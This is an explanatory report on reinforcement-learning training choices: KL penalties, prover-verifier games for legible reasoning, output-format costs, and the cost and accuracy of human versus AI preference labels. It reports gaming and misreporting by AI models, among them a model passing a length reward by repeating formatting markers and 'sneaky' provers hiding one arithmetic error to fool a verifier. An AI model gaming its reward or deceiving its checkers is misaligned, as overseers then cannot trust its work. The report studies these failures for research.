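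Dropping the penalty also worsened calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Li and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common one as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10 points before training, 12.5 after training with the penalty, and 21 after training without it. The pattern was the same for the 7-billion-parameter model and for two other training algorithms, one of them DAPO's.

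Li and colleagues blame the reward, which depends only on the final answer but applies to every word of the working. Training therefore reinforces faulty steps that happen to lead to a right answer, and discourages sound steps when a single slip spoils the solution. To separate these effects, they trained some models only on right answers and others only on wrong ones. Training on wrong answers did more damage. Without the KL penalty, it cut the MATH score from 41% to 29% and the TruthfulQA score from 49% to 31%. With the penalty, the scores fell only to 40% and 42%.

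Hong and colleagues also found that the model trained with the penalty did better on general tests of image understanding but was worse at reasoning.

The KL penalty also preserves abilities that the reward doesn't measure, a use that DAPO's argument doesn't cover. Even a perfect check of maths answers does nothing to preserve a model's tendency to express uncertainty. A company selling a general chatbot would probably care about losing that tendency, but a team aiming for a high score on a maths exam might never notice.

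A more selective penalty may avoid most of the trade-off. The ordinary penalty is strongest when a model starts using words that the reference model would almost never have written, and a new way of reasoning may need such words. Li and colleagues capped this strength. For a word that has become 1,000 times more likely, the ordinary penalty has a strength of 7.9 and theirs has a strength of 0.22, before the weight is applied. With their version, the smaller model gained 19 points on MATH, compared with 20 without a penalty. It scored 46.5% on TruthfulQA and had a calibration gap of 13 points.

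Hong and colleagues instead relaxed the penalty for right answers to hard questions. If seven of eight attempts fail, the one that succeeds incurs only 29% of the usual penalty. A model trained this way scored 66.1% on MathVista, higher than with the full penalty or with none. Both groups were testing their own methods on small models, so a large developer would want to see the results repeated. But if they hold up, keeping a cap in reasoning training could sacrifice very little performance.

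### What other training recipes do

Among recipes that keep the penalty, its weight varies widely, from 0.0001 (Liao and colleagues) to 0.04 (Li and colleagues, who describe their choice as common practice). Zhao and colleagues used 0.005 for maths and 0.01 for programming, where they also lowered the learning rate.

Hong and colleagues describe two methods that change the penalty during training, both for models that take images. MM-Eureka leaves the penalty out while the model learns general reasoning, then brings it back for a second stage on particular subjects where performance is uneven. OThink-MR1 starts with a weak penalty and gradually strengthens it. Both let the model explore early and restrain it later, which is consistent with the decline that Hong and colleagues saw late in training without a penalty.

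These recipes are a poor guide to what the leading AI companies do. DAPO's model is the largest in the experiments described here, and most of the others have 1 to 7 billion parameters. *DAPO* says that OpenAI and DeepSeek concealed key training details of o1 and R1, their early reasoning models, and that other researchers were struggling to reproduce the results. A company could have dropped the penalty, or kept it only for some subjects, without outsiders knowing.

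### Can a model fool the check?

The argument for dropping the cap assumes that the check measures what the developer wants. Liao and colleagues documented a case where it didn't. In some runs, they wanted the model to describe what it saw in a video before answering. A program could verify the answer but not whether the model had looked at the video, so they rewarded the model for following a set format, with one part for the observations and another for the answer.

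The model sometimes produced a response that passed the format check but contained no observations, so Liao and colleagues added a reward for length. In some responses, the model then met the length requirement by repeating the formatting markers, with no more thought than before. The team's usual KL weight of 0.0001 was evidently too small to prevent this.

The model exploited the rules that stood in for something the program couldn't check. It had not found a way to make wrong answers pass as right. But developers add such rules whenever they care about more than the final answer, and a reward that combines them with a reliable check is only partly verifiable.

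A rule can also wrongly penalize good work without anyone having fooled it. *DAPO* at first penalized any answer that ran past the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound. Ignoring those answers during training raised its score from 30% to 36%, the first of its five improvements.

A more direct test of removing the penalty would use a reward that is easy to satisfy. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, came close to such a test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems with no KL penalty in any run. The model was rewarded for passing tests in one run and for being confident in its own output in four others, each using a different measure of confidence.

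The model rewarded for passing tests trained stably and reached 15.4% on a coding benchmark after 100 steps. One of the four confidence rewards reached 16.6% at step 30, but all four then stalled or declined. Short answers made the models more confident, so training with these rewards shortened their responses from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer by step 100. The model rewarded for passing tests still wrote about 5,300.

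Zhao and colleagues had used one of these confidence rewards with a KL penalty and got maths results close to those from a verifiable reward. The penalty may not explain why their results differed from Jin and colleagues', because the two experiments also used different models, training problems and learning rates. Jin and colleagues never added a penalty, so their experiment can't show whether one would have prevented the collapse. It does show that training without a penalty can go well with one reward and badly with another, even when the model and the problems are the same.

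Raters' approval is a better guide to quality than a model's own confidence, but a model can still learn to win approval without improving. The DAPO team's decision is therefore weak evidence of what developers would do when raters supply the reward. The team dropped a KL penalty that they thought was holding back their model, and they trusted the check that remained. They also treat RLHF as a different case, in which staying near the initial model is part of the goal. A developer training on raters' judgements also has a selfish reason to keep some limit on how far the model moves, because optimizing past the point where quality peaks makes the product worse.

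That reason is weaker when the damage is hard to see. Developers can train the same model on maths problems, scored by a verifiable reward, and on conversations, scored by a reward model. If they choose the KL weight based on maths scores, they could end up removing the KL penalty from the conversations as well.

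## Training models to write answers that people can check

An automatic check of the final answer doesn't reward a model for showing reasoning that people can follow. This matters on tasks with no answer key, where a rater has to judge the reasoning. In July 2024, researchers at OpenAI measured the legibility tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to make its reasoning easy to check. They compared that model's accuracy with that of a model trained only to get the right answer.

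In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math word problems. They first trained a model by rewarding it only for verifiably correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even though the final answers were still right.

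Raters then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. Their judgements were used only to test the models, not to train them. Raters could reliably tell which of the starting model's solutions were correct. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, most of all on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where a developer would most need their help.

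### Helpful and sneaky provers

To keep the working readable, the researchers adapted a 2021 design called the prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover is instructed to play one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, the solutions must be incorrect but still score highly.

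Ideally, the helpful prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, however cleverly the sneaky prover words it. A weak checker could then trust answers it could not have found. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, for idealized players, the game has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold, though real models can only approximate this.

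Training ran in rounds on problems with known answers. Half the problems went to the verifier and half to the prover, so the two never trained on the same problem. In each round, a fresh copy of the verifier learned from pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, much as InstructGPT's reward model learned from raters' choices. The solutions came from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. Then a fresh copy of the prover trained against the new verifier.

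The prover's reward depended on how a solution's verifier score compared with the average for several solutions to the same problem. A solution that scored below average got a flat −1. One that scored above average got its margin over the average if its answer suited the prover's role, and the negative of that margin if it didn't. The researchers also tried a reward that put the role first and convincingness second, but it worked less well. The helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the styles instead of finding the mistakes.

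The sneaky prover's tricks became subtler over the rounds. One early problem asked how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after a boy had sold 60% of them. The prover's solution included speculation that relatives might have pressured him into selling. By round 3, the only mistake in a solution about two flatmates buying paint was one division, which gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. That error raised the order from three gallons to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

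The verifier also improved. The researchers attacked it with new provers trained for up to 8,000 steps only to fool it. A verifier a hundredth of the prover's size withstood every attack after the initial round. With a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, some attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

### The tax, and how well the tests support it

In the main human test, 75 raters made almost 16,000 judgements. By the last round, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they judged the starting model's, and the helpful prover solved many more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, read the results as about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone, a "legibility tax" of 20 percentage points.

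That gap depends on when training stopped. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow. A fair comparison with that earlier model would have shown a smaller gap, but they knew of no principled rule for when to stop.

The test also left out problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong. It therefore measures how well raters judge a model's work on problems of medium difficulty, not on problems the model always gets wrong.

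The finding that later sneaky solutions fooled raters more often comes from a separate pilot study, which the researchers call potentially flawed. It had only 10 raters, who had a minute for each solution. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so they may have become more skilled or more tired as they went. The evidence that the training makes honest work easier to check is therefore much better than the evidence on how raters cope with deliberate deception.

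The method also worked only when the verifier was smaller than the prover, but not too much smaller, with size measured by the computing used to train each model. Verifiers between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's size gave similar results. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. In one sample, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful notations" and then gave a child's age in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the prover ended up accurate but hard to follow.

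Poorly chosen training settings may have caused both failures. But Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. This matters for more capable models because the verifier stands in for a person. A developer can enlarge the verifier as the prover grows, but solutions that are clear to a larger verifier may no longer be clear to a human rater.

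### What 20 points cost in computing

Under Leike's conversion, the tax is the extra computing that the checkable model needs to match the other model's 80%. Its size depends mostly on how the developer chooses among several attempts. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of being right, two attempts both fail 16% of the time, so a method that always picked a correct attempt when there was one would reach 84%. Taking the majority answer from three attempts would reach only 65%.

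| How the developer picks an answer | Accuracy | Average attempts | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selector, two attempts at every problem | 84% | 2 | 100% |
| Perfect selector, second attempt only if the first is wrong | 84% | 1.4 | 40% |
| Majority of three | 65% | 3 | 200% |
| Majority of 17 | 80% | 17 | 1,600% |

The majority figures are for the case where all wrong attempts give the same answer. In arithmetic, wrong answers often differ, which makes the right answer more likely to get the most votes. If no two wrong answers ever matched and the developer broke ties at random, three attempts would produce the right answer 74% of the time.

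A perfect selector would need to know the answers already, so a developer would have to use something like the trained verifier. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size takes very little compute to run, and Kirchner and colleagues found that verifiers from later rounds were better at picking a correct solution from a mix of correct and incorrect ones. The training that lowers accuracy therefore also produces a verifier that can help recover some of it. But as with a reward model, picking the solutions that the verifier scores highest also favors wrong solutions that it overrates.

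It is also doubtful that each attempt has an independent 60% chance of being correct. On about a third of the problems in each round, 128 attempts were either all correct or all wrong. That would practically never happen with independent chances, so some problems must be much easier for the model than others. The split between always correct and always wrong is unpublished, but suppose it was even. The model would then need a 65% chance on each remaining problem to average 60%. Two attempts with a perfect selector would reach 75%, and three would reach about 80%, but no number of attempts could pass 83%. If the model had always failed on the whole third, the ceiling would be 67%, and no amount of computing would make up for the tax.

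### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The prover in the 2024 experiment had to find an answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues noted that this may have exaggerated the tax, and suggested that one model could solve the problem while another turned its rough working into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver only for correct answers and then froze it. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them, and was penalized for changing the final answer. A sneaky translator tried to get wrong answers past the verifier, and was given the correct answer so that it could avoid producing it.

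The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. The researchers' version of the 2024 method, which used a single model for both jobs, got 22.3% right.

The near-match between 57.0% and 56.9% is convincing, because a translator that almost never changes the answer can hardly lower the score. The 22.3% is less convincing. It implies a loss of about 35 points, far more than in the original experiment, but Kim and Lee departed from that experiment by using a different training algorithm, giving the sneaky prover the correct answers, and changing how they trained and used the verifier. They also suggest that the single model may have done badly because it could not reason before writing its checkable solution. If so, letting it reason first might remove much of the loss without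 a separate translator. Current reasoning models already reason before answering, so the 2024 figure may overstate what they would lose.

Nobody has tested whether people find the translations easier to check. The solver and translator were both versions of Llama-2-7b, an open model from 2023 that scored 9.6% on the same test before training. The verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as the translator.

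A sample from the last round shows why a human test matters. The problem says that people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and asks for the total. The faithful translation listed 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation had the same steps but gave the answer as 126. Kim and Lee describe the faithful version as getting straight to the point, but training had removed the only step that distinguishes the right solution from the wrong one. A rater could still add 42 and 126, but on a harder problem the missing step might be the one the rater needed to check.

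Translation adds computing every time the model answers. If the translator is as large as the solver and writes about as much text, the total roughly doubles. Attempting every problem twice would take as much computing, but translation gives the developer the solver's full accuracy without needing a selector. A company could translate only the answers that someone will check. If raters saw one answer in a hundred, translation would add about 1% to the computing.

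A more basic limit of both methods is that the verifier needs known answers to learn from, so developers can train with them only on tasks where they can already use a verifiable reward. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained to write clearly on such tasks would also write clearly on others, but they trained on only one dataset and could not test this. It is unknown how much developers would have to give up to make advice or essays legible, where raters are hardest to replace.

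### Fixed formats

A developer can also restrict the format without training a verifier, by requiring set headings, named fields or a maximum length. Most research on how this affects a model's performance concerns output that other software has to read, usually JSON, in which a model might put its reasoning in one named field and its answer in another. This research shows what happens when a model has to solve a problem and follow a format at the same time, although a company wouldn't lay out text for raters this way.

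*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared answers in free text with answers in JSON and similar formats. On grade-school maths, Llama 3 8B scored 75% in free text, 65% when told to use JSON, and 49% when it also had to use particular fields. When models answered freely and then converted the answer to the format, they did almost as well as with free text. On classification tasks, strict formats sometimes helped, perhaps because they limited the model to valid choices.

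Some of the losses had mundane causes. On one reasoning task, GPT-3.5 in its JSON mode always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning came too late to help. Claude 3 Haiku's score on grade-school maths fell from 87% to 23% when its answers had to follow a set of required fields, but 60% of its JSON answers on that task had parsing errors.

In November 2024, Kurt published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, on the blog of .txt, a company that works on structured output. For Llama 3 8B, the rebuttal attributed most of the performance loss to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of an AI model to extract the answers. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, a post on dylancastillo.co, found the rebuttal compelling for that model but still concluded that structured output can lower performance.

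*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), a larger study with ten models and four formats, supports part of each side. In 144 comparisons on open-weight models (models that anyone can download) across maths, science and logic puzzles, accuracy fell significantly in 72 and rose significantly in four. Most of the loss came from asking for the format. Adding software that blocks any word that would break the format caused little further loss. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy or improved when they were asked for the format without that software.

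Separating the two jobs worked here too. When a model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second pass, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. Letting the model think privately before it answered raised accuracy in 43 but lowered it in 11. The second pass roughly doubled the number of tokens, much as Kim and Lee's translator did. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do both jobs in one pass. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and then it has to follow the format.

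### Length limits and harder problems

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) is consistent with the finding on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it reports a large drop in Haiku's accuracy with one JSON format. On 100 hard competition problems, Haiku scored 89% in free text and 53% in JSON with separate fields for understanding the problem, listing known values, choosing an approach and verifying each step. With a single field for reasoning, its accuracy didn't drop.

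Most of the drop came from a length limit. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens per response, which was enough for every free-text answer, but Haiku ran out of space on 49% of problems when it used the elaborate format. Nearly all of those cut-off responses were wrong.

| Haiku 4.5 | Token limit | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| JSON | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
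| JSON | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| JSON | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

A length limit that includes the reasoning can therefore greatly lower the score of a model that writes long reasoning, while barely affecting a more concise one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the same problems with a median of 94 tokens, compared with 665 for Haiku, and its score didn't drop in JSON under the lower limit. The limit didn't explain GPT-4o-mini's drop from 62% to 34%, since that model never ran out of space and a higher limit didn't help.

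Removing the reasoning altogether was worse. GPT-4o scored 56% in free text and 17% when it could give only an answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 10% when Fan forced it to submit its answer directly to a software tool, which in practice left no room for reasoning.

Fan argues that a format lowers a model's accuracy only slightly when a problem is easy for the model, and more when the problem is close to its limit. That would be a problem for developers, because they train models largely on problems near the limit of their ability. But the evidence from the strongest model is weak. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96% to 91% on competition maths, a difference of seven problems out of 133 that could be due to chance. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 cases. Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93% to 60% and 63% when Fan reran the elaborate format.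 Fan attributes this to a change in Anthropic's service, but if that is wrong, the format may lower Sonnet's accuracy after all.

### Restricting what raters see

Across these experiments, large losses tend to appear when the model has to reason inside the restricted format, and they mostly shrink when it can reason first. Raters need only the finished answer to be short and orderly, so a developer can let the model reason in private and apply the format only to the answer. This uses extra tokens and may lower accuracy by a point or two.

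A drawback is that raters then can't correct faulty reasoning that leads to a presentable answer. A translation justifies the solver's answer but doesn't have to match how the solver reached it.

The experiments on formats also measured only how much accuracy models lost by using them. None trained a model on raters' judgements of structured answers, so they don't show whether the structure would have made raters harder to fool. A model trained to use a format may also learn to do so without losing accuracy. Lee and colleagues think training like this may explain why recent closed models do so well, but the companies haven't published enough about their methods to confirm it.

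Reasoning first is also less helpful when the text itself is the product. Lee and colleagues had models write essays and other pieces in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and an AI judge scored the results. Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points on a 100-point scale when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but only 0.5 when it wrote freely and converted the text afterwards. Conversion worked because LaTeX can hold everything in the original. But a 48-token limit on a summary forces the model to leave out most of what a full page would contain, however carefully it reasons first.

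## Several raters for each judgement, and the cheaper AI judge

A short, orderly answer can still mislead the person judging it. Aggregation guards against this by having several people judge the same comparison. How much it helps depends on how often each rater is right and whether raters tend to make the same mistakes.

### What a majority vote adds

If each rater picks the better of two answers with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

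p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the case where all three are right, and the second the case where exactly two are.

| Each rater is right | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 45% | 43% | 41% | 38% |

When each rater is right 70% of the time, going from one rater to three raises the accuracy of the majority label by 8 points, and going from three to five raises it by another 5. If that figure is below 50%, adding raters makes the label less accurate, because a larger panel more reliably reflects what most raters believe, and most of them are wrong.

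If each rater is right 70% of the time, adding a second doesn't make the labels more accurate. The developer has to break ties at random, so the labels are still right 70% of the time overall. But a third rater can change the label only when the first two disagree, which happens on 42% of comparisons. A developer who brings in a third rater only for those gets the same labels as one who always uses three, with an average of 2.4 raters per comparison. Similarly, a developer who wants the majority label from five raters can stop as soon as three agree, which takes an average of 3.9 raters.

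### Shared mistakes

All these figures depend on raters making mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in a fifth of comparisons the worse answer has a confident tone that fools most people, so each rater is right only 30% of the time. On the rest, each is right 80% of the time. A single rater's average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of three is right 76% of the time and a majority of five 79%, and adding more raters never raises this above 81%. On the comparisons with the confident tone, accuracy falls from 30% with one rater to 22% with three and 16% with five.

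Those comparisons matter most, because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the reward model overrates. Combining several raters' judgements mostly removes random errors, which are less dangerous than shared ones. If raters slip at random, the better answer still wins more often than it loses, so a reward model trained on many comparisons can still learn which kind of answer is better. A mistake that raters share consistently trains the reward model to prefer the wrong kind of answer, and a majority vote makes that mistake more consistent.

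### The price of a label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that a human label costs $0.67 and an AI label $0.06. They calculated the human figure from Google Cloud's 2023 price list, at about 11 cents per 50 words and an average of 304 words per task (a post with two summaries). They based the AI figure on GPT-4's prices and included the cost of having the judge explain its choice and read each pair in both orders. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reused the human figure but mistakenly described it as what Lee and colleagues had paid for their labels.

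AI labels have become much cheaper since then. In February 2025, *Balancing the Budget* reported a cost of $0.0011 per preference label from GPT-4o, at $2.50 per million tokens. That cost covers 440 tokens, about a quarter of what Lee and colleagues had allowed for. At the new token price, their longer procedure would have cost about half a cent, less than a tenth of the 2023 figure.

The price of human labels shows no such fall. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a label by the AI company Skywork's own team at between $0.10 and $0.70. Experts cost more. Scale AI, which supplied the raters for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, sets pay by project, expertise and local cost of living, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). The expert row below is hypothetical and assumes $60 an hour and five minutes per label.

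| Source of labels | Price per label | 100,000 comparisons, one label each | Five labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, 2023 price list | $0.67 | $67,000 | $335,000 |
| Skywork's raters, 2025 | $0.10–0.70 | $10,000–70,000 | $50,000–350,000 |
| Experts (hypothetical) | $5 | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| GPT-4, 2023 | $0.06 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| GPT-4o, February 2025 | $0.0011 | $110 | $550 |

A company that trains frontier models could probably afford any of these sums, but the price gap between human and AI labels has widened. A human label cost 11 times as much as an AI label on the 2023 figures, and costs about 600 times as much with the 2025 AI price. This makes it harder to justify paying for each extra human rater.

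The $0.67 estimate is also for very short texts. At the same rate per word, a comparison with 1,500 words to read would cost about $3.30. Limiting the length of answers therefore makes it cheaper to use several raters, since five raters can each judge a 300-word comparison for the price of one rater judging a 1,500-word comparison.

### The time it takes

Skywork's labelling took about nine months. Fewer than 20 trained raters, some of them unpaid co-authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At 2,500 a week, 100,000 labels take 40 weeks, about as long as OpenAI's whole first RLHF pipeline for GPT-3 took. If five raters judged each comparison, the same team would need 200 weeks.

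A determined company could go much faster. Skywork's raters spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. Even at five minutes a pair, ten raters could produce 2,500 labels a week by working about 21 hours each.

A company can also shorten the delay by hiring more people, but this adds recruitment and training costs. If these come to $500 per rater, they add 10 cents to each label when 20 raters produce 100,000 labels over 40 weeks. Collecting 500,000 labels in eight weeks at the same pace per rater would take 500 raters and add 50 cents to each label. Pay per label might also have to rise. If Skywork's five-minute labels were the ones that cost $0.70, they cost only $8.40 an hour.

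Slow labelling can also make the labels out of date, because a developer that waits 40 weeks for them may by then have a newer model whose answers differ from the ones the raters saw.

### More raters or more comparisons

A developer with money for 300,000 labels can put three raters on each of 100,000 comparisons or one rater on each of 300,000. Researchers have studied this choice since at least 2008, when Sheng and colleagues examined it. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) cites their work.

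As a rough rule from learning theory, the amount of data a model needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the share of labels that are wrong at random. If raters are wrong 30% of the time, one label is worth 0.16 of a perfect label and a majority vote of three is worth 0.32, so using three raters doubles the value of a comparison but triples the cost of labelling it. The 300,000 labels are worth 48,000 perfect ones when each goes to a new comparison and 32,000 when each comparison gets three. By this rule, three raters per comparison become the better choice only if producing a new comparison costs at least about as much as one label. That is unlikely for a chatbot that can write two more answers almost for free, but possible if experts have to write the prompts.

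*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how large N should be when a developer picks the best of N candidate answers before forming a comparison. It recommends a larger N when human labels are scarce, and a smaller N with more comparisons when AI judges make labels cheap. The paper says a knockout tournament can find the best of N with about log₂N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. Finding the best of eight takes three rounds and seven comparisons, so it costs more than the paper suggests.

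A developer can also choose more carefully which pairs to label. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) proposes a method meant to get the most information from each human judgement, and reports that it produced more varied and higher-quality labels on a limited budget.

Developers usually collect one rating per comparison, which is consistent with the arithmetic. *ResponseRank* (2025) imitated this practice using MultiPref, a public dataset with four ratings for every comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. It trained on one of the four ratings, drawn at random, and used the majority vote only for testing. Collecting several ratings per comparison costs much less for a test set. Five raters on 5,000 test comparisons cost $16,750 at $0.67 per rating, and reliable test labels help a developer notice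 when training has gone wrong.

More comparisons don't help if their labels are poor. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on many public datasets and scored each one on seven benchmarks. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 averaged 63.6 points, and its successor, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), averaged 68.2. UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge, averaged 68.8. All the datasets combined averaged 68.9, below the best single dataset's 69.4, so volume alone isn't enough. The datasets differ in size and subject as well as labeller, so these scores don't show whether people or AI judges label better.

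The arithmetic assumes random errors, which extra comparisons can average out. If raters share a mistake, it survives both options.

### Making each rater more accurate

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets. They model a rater as someone who judges some comparisons carefully and guesses at random on the rest. If a careful judgement is right 80% of the time and a rater guesses on a third of comparisons, the rater is right 70% of the time. If checks and bonuses cut the guessing to about a twentieth of comparisons, one rater is right 78% of the time, the same as a majority vote of three raters who guess on a third.

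Companies often check raters against experts, but when people can legitimately prefer different answers, disagreeing with an expert isn't a sign of carelessness. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether a rater's judgements are consistent with one another. They also find that checking four times as many labels cuts the company's loss from imperfect monitoring by three quarters when pay rises steadily with measured quality, but by only a little more than half with a pass-or-fail bonus.

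None of this catches a rater who is careful but consistently fooled. Skywork's experience is more useful for that problem. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had the same people label three similar sets of comparisons, each in a different way, then measured how much each set improved a reward model that started at 71.0 points.

| What raters had to work with | Gain in reward-model score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
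| The same, with AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
| The notes, plus search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | +3.2 |

The differences between the three sets accounted for at most 0.6 points, so the gain from tools is probably real. The procedure required searching the web for factual questions and running the program for code. These steps address errors that many raters would share, such as believing a plausible falsehood. One person with a search engine can often expose a false claim that five people with no way to check it cannot.

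### What a majority does to real disagreement

Raters can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that aggregation recovers a true signal when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views on it and have a fair way to express them. Raters often don't meet these conditions. If some take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean emotionally supportive, their majority vote doesn't measure either quality.

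In two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that rater inconsistency systematically pushed results in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Mean ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. A majority verdict can therefore depend heavily on which raters are kept, though this doesn't prove that the new verdicts are better.

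Majority voting can also discard a minority's view. Sarumi and colleagues describe a dataset in which a moderate woman, a liberal woman and a conservative man labelled Arabic tweets for sexism. Under majority voting, each person's view counts only when another shares it. In a dataset of tweets about Brexit, three Muslim immigrants and three people from a Western background judged hate speech. If they split along group lines, there is no majority.

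Coyne suggests keeping the share of votes when the aim is to learn a community's standards, so that a vote of 3 to 2 enters training as 60% instead of as a win. If 60% of people prefer answer A, training on single labels leads the reward model to score A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. A majority of five raters picks A 68% of the time, so training on majority votes raises the gap to 0.77.

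Majority labels from five raters thus nearly double the gap in scores for a mild preference. In ideal training with a KL penalty, doubling every gap has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight. A developer who adds raters but neither changes the weight nor rescales the rewards may loosen the cap unintentionally.

### Training on AI labels

Replacing raters with an AI judge is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lee and colleagues at Google compared it with human feedback by training small language models on three tasks, using either existing human labels or labels from PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the last two columns show how often people preferred the trained model to the version before training. For harmless dialogue, they show the percentage of responses people considered harmless, which was 64% before training.

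| Task | Reward model agrees with people: human labels | AI labels | Trained model's result: human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79% | 74% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76% | 68% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72% | 70% | 76% | 88% |

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, but the language models trained with them did just as well on two tasks and better on the third. When people compared summaries from the two kinds of language model directly, they chose each half the time. Training on both kinds of labels was no better than training on human labels alone.

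This is a strong argument for the AI judge when a developer is choosing between $67,000 and a few hundred dollars, but it provides little evidence about hardening. People assessed the results by reading them, so a falsehood that fooled both them and the AI judge would have counted in the model's favour. Lee and colleagues also used a KL penalty and chose the final model from several points in training after inspecting its answers, so they did not test what happens when a model trains hard enough to exploit its judge, as Llama 3.1 later did with its invented policies.

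Spending the savings on asking the AI judge many times may not improve its judgements. Lee and colleagues tried averaging 16 judgements from PaLM 2 Large. Agreement with people was 78% for a single judgement and between 73% and 76% for the average, depending on how much randomness they allowed. The single judgement used no randomness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Still, repeated answers from one model share that model's biases. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, the large judge chose the summary in the same position 18% of the time, and the smallest judge did so 56% of the time. Having the judge read each pair in both orders cancels this bias, but the researchers had to know to look for it first.

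### People and AI judges together

Skywork used people to guide the AI judges. The team gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources. Raters carefully labelled a small part of them, and AI judges labelled more, with up to eight similar human-labelled examples for reference each time. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it against the human ones, and looked for new comparisons like those the model had got wrong. The team repeated this cycle eight times. The reward models and AI judges then sorted the remaining millions with no further human work. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 comparisons, under 2% of the 26 million the team kept.

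In a one-cycle test, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that filtering by AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to their result. The gap between scores with and without human guidance grew over all eight cycles. The final score was about 74 without guidance and 79 with it, or 83 when the team also reversed the labels it had judged wrong.

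In the team's worked example, a developer with $50,000 can buy either 100,000 human labels at $0.50 each, or 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided AI labels at $0.05 each. The second plan also includes several million automatic labels at a cent each, but the human and guided AI labels already use up the budget. Three million automatic labels would bring the total to $80,000.

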